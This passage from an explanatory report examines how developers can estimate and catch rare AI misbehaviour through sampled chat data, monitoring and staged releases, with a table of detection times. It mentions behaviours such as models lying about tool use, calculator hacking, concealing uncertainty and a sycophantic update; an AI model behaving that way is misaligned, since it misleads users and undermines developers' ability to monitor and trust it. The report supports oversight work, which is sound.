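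Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that 100,000 samples will probably reveal a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003%, as the rule of three implies. However, this is the behaviour's rate in WildChat conversations, which can differ from its rate in real use. In a comparison that included two more models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. For most of the behaviours Sheahan and Carroll tracked, an error that large matters more than the sampling error.

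The method did worst on the six categories of behaviour connected with agents and tools, which include lying about tools and calculator hacking. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. An outside tester would probably learn little from WildChat about false claims to have run a tool.

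Outside testers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error on misaligned behaviour in the main study rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. For concealed uncertainty, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

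### Staged release as continued sampling

In a staged release, the developer first gives the update to a small share of users and expands access if no serious problem appears. Statistically, this continues the test with real conversations and the real software. Users who still have the old version provide a comparison sample from the same period, which avoids many of the problems with old logs.

The table shows how long a service with a million conversations a day takes to reach a 95% chance of at least one failure.

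| Failure rate | Conversations needed | With 1% of traffic | With all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | about 30 million | 8 years | 30 days |

These times assume that the developer notices every failure. If monitoring detects only a share s of them, the waiting times are 1/s times as long, and an average of 1/s failures happen before one is detected, counting the detected one. If a developer grades 10% of conversations with a grader that catches 70% of failures, s is 7%, so the average is about 14 failures. If the developer instead waits for five complaints, and users report 1 failure in 100, about 500 failures happen first. Neither number depends on the failure rate or the size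 of the first stage, so a smaller stage only spreads the same failures over a longer period.

The share of traffic that receives an update still matters after evidence of a fault arrives, because investigating and withdrawing the update takes time. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a service that would have 1,000 failures a day with the update on all its traffic would have only ten with it on 1%. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Anthropic took longer to find its routing fault, which it fixed on 4 September, 30 days after it began. This was partly because early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers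 could read.

A staged release can miss a common behaviour if the developer monitors the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a first stage, but it measured whether people liked the update, so their approval counted in the update's favour. In the invented example, the developer could instead check each conversation against the tool log. If it checks the results continuously, using the confidence sequence described earlier, it needs 45,100 conversations without a failure to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. At 1% of traffic, this takes about four and a half days.

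The first users of a new version bear the risk of a missed regression, along with anyone affected by what the model does for them, and they may not know the version has changed. OpenAI did not announce its GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later proposed an optional "alpha" phase for people who want to give feedback before a release. Volunteers agree to the risk, but they may use the model differently from other people, so their conversations are a less reliable sample of ordinary use.

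A staged release offers little protection against a very rare failure that could be catastrophic. If the failure occurs at a rate of 1 in 10 million, a month of serving 1% of traffic has only a 3% chance of producing it even once. The developer would then probably expand the release, and would learn of the problem only from the first catastrophe.
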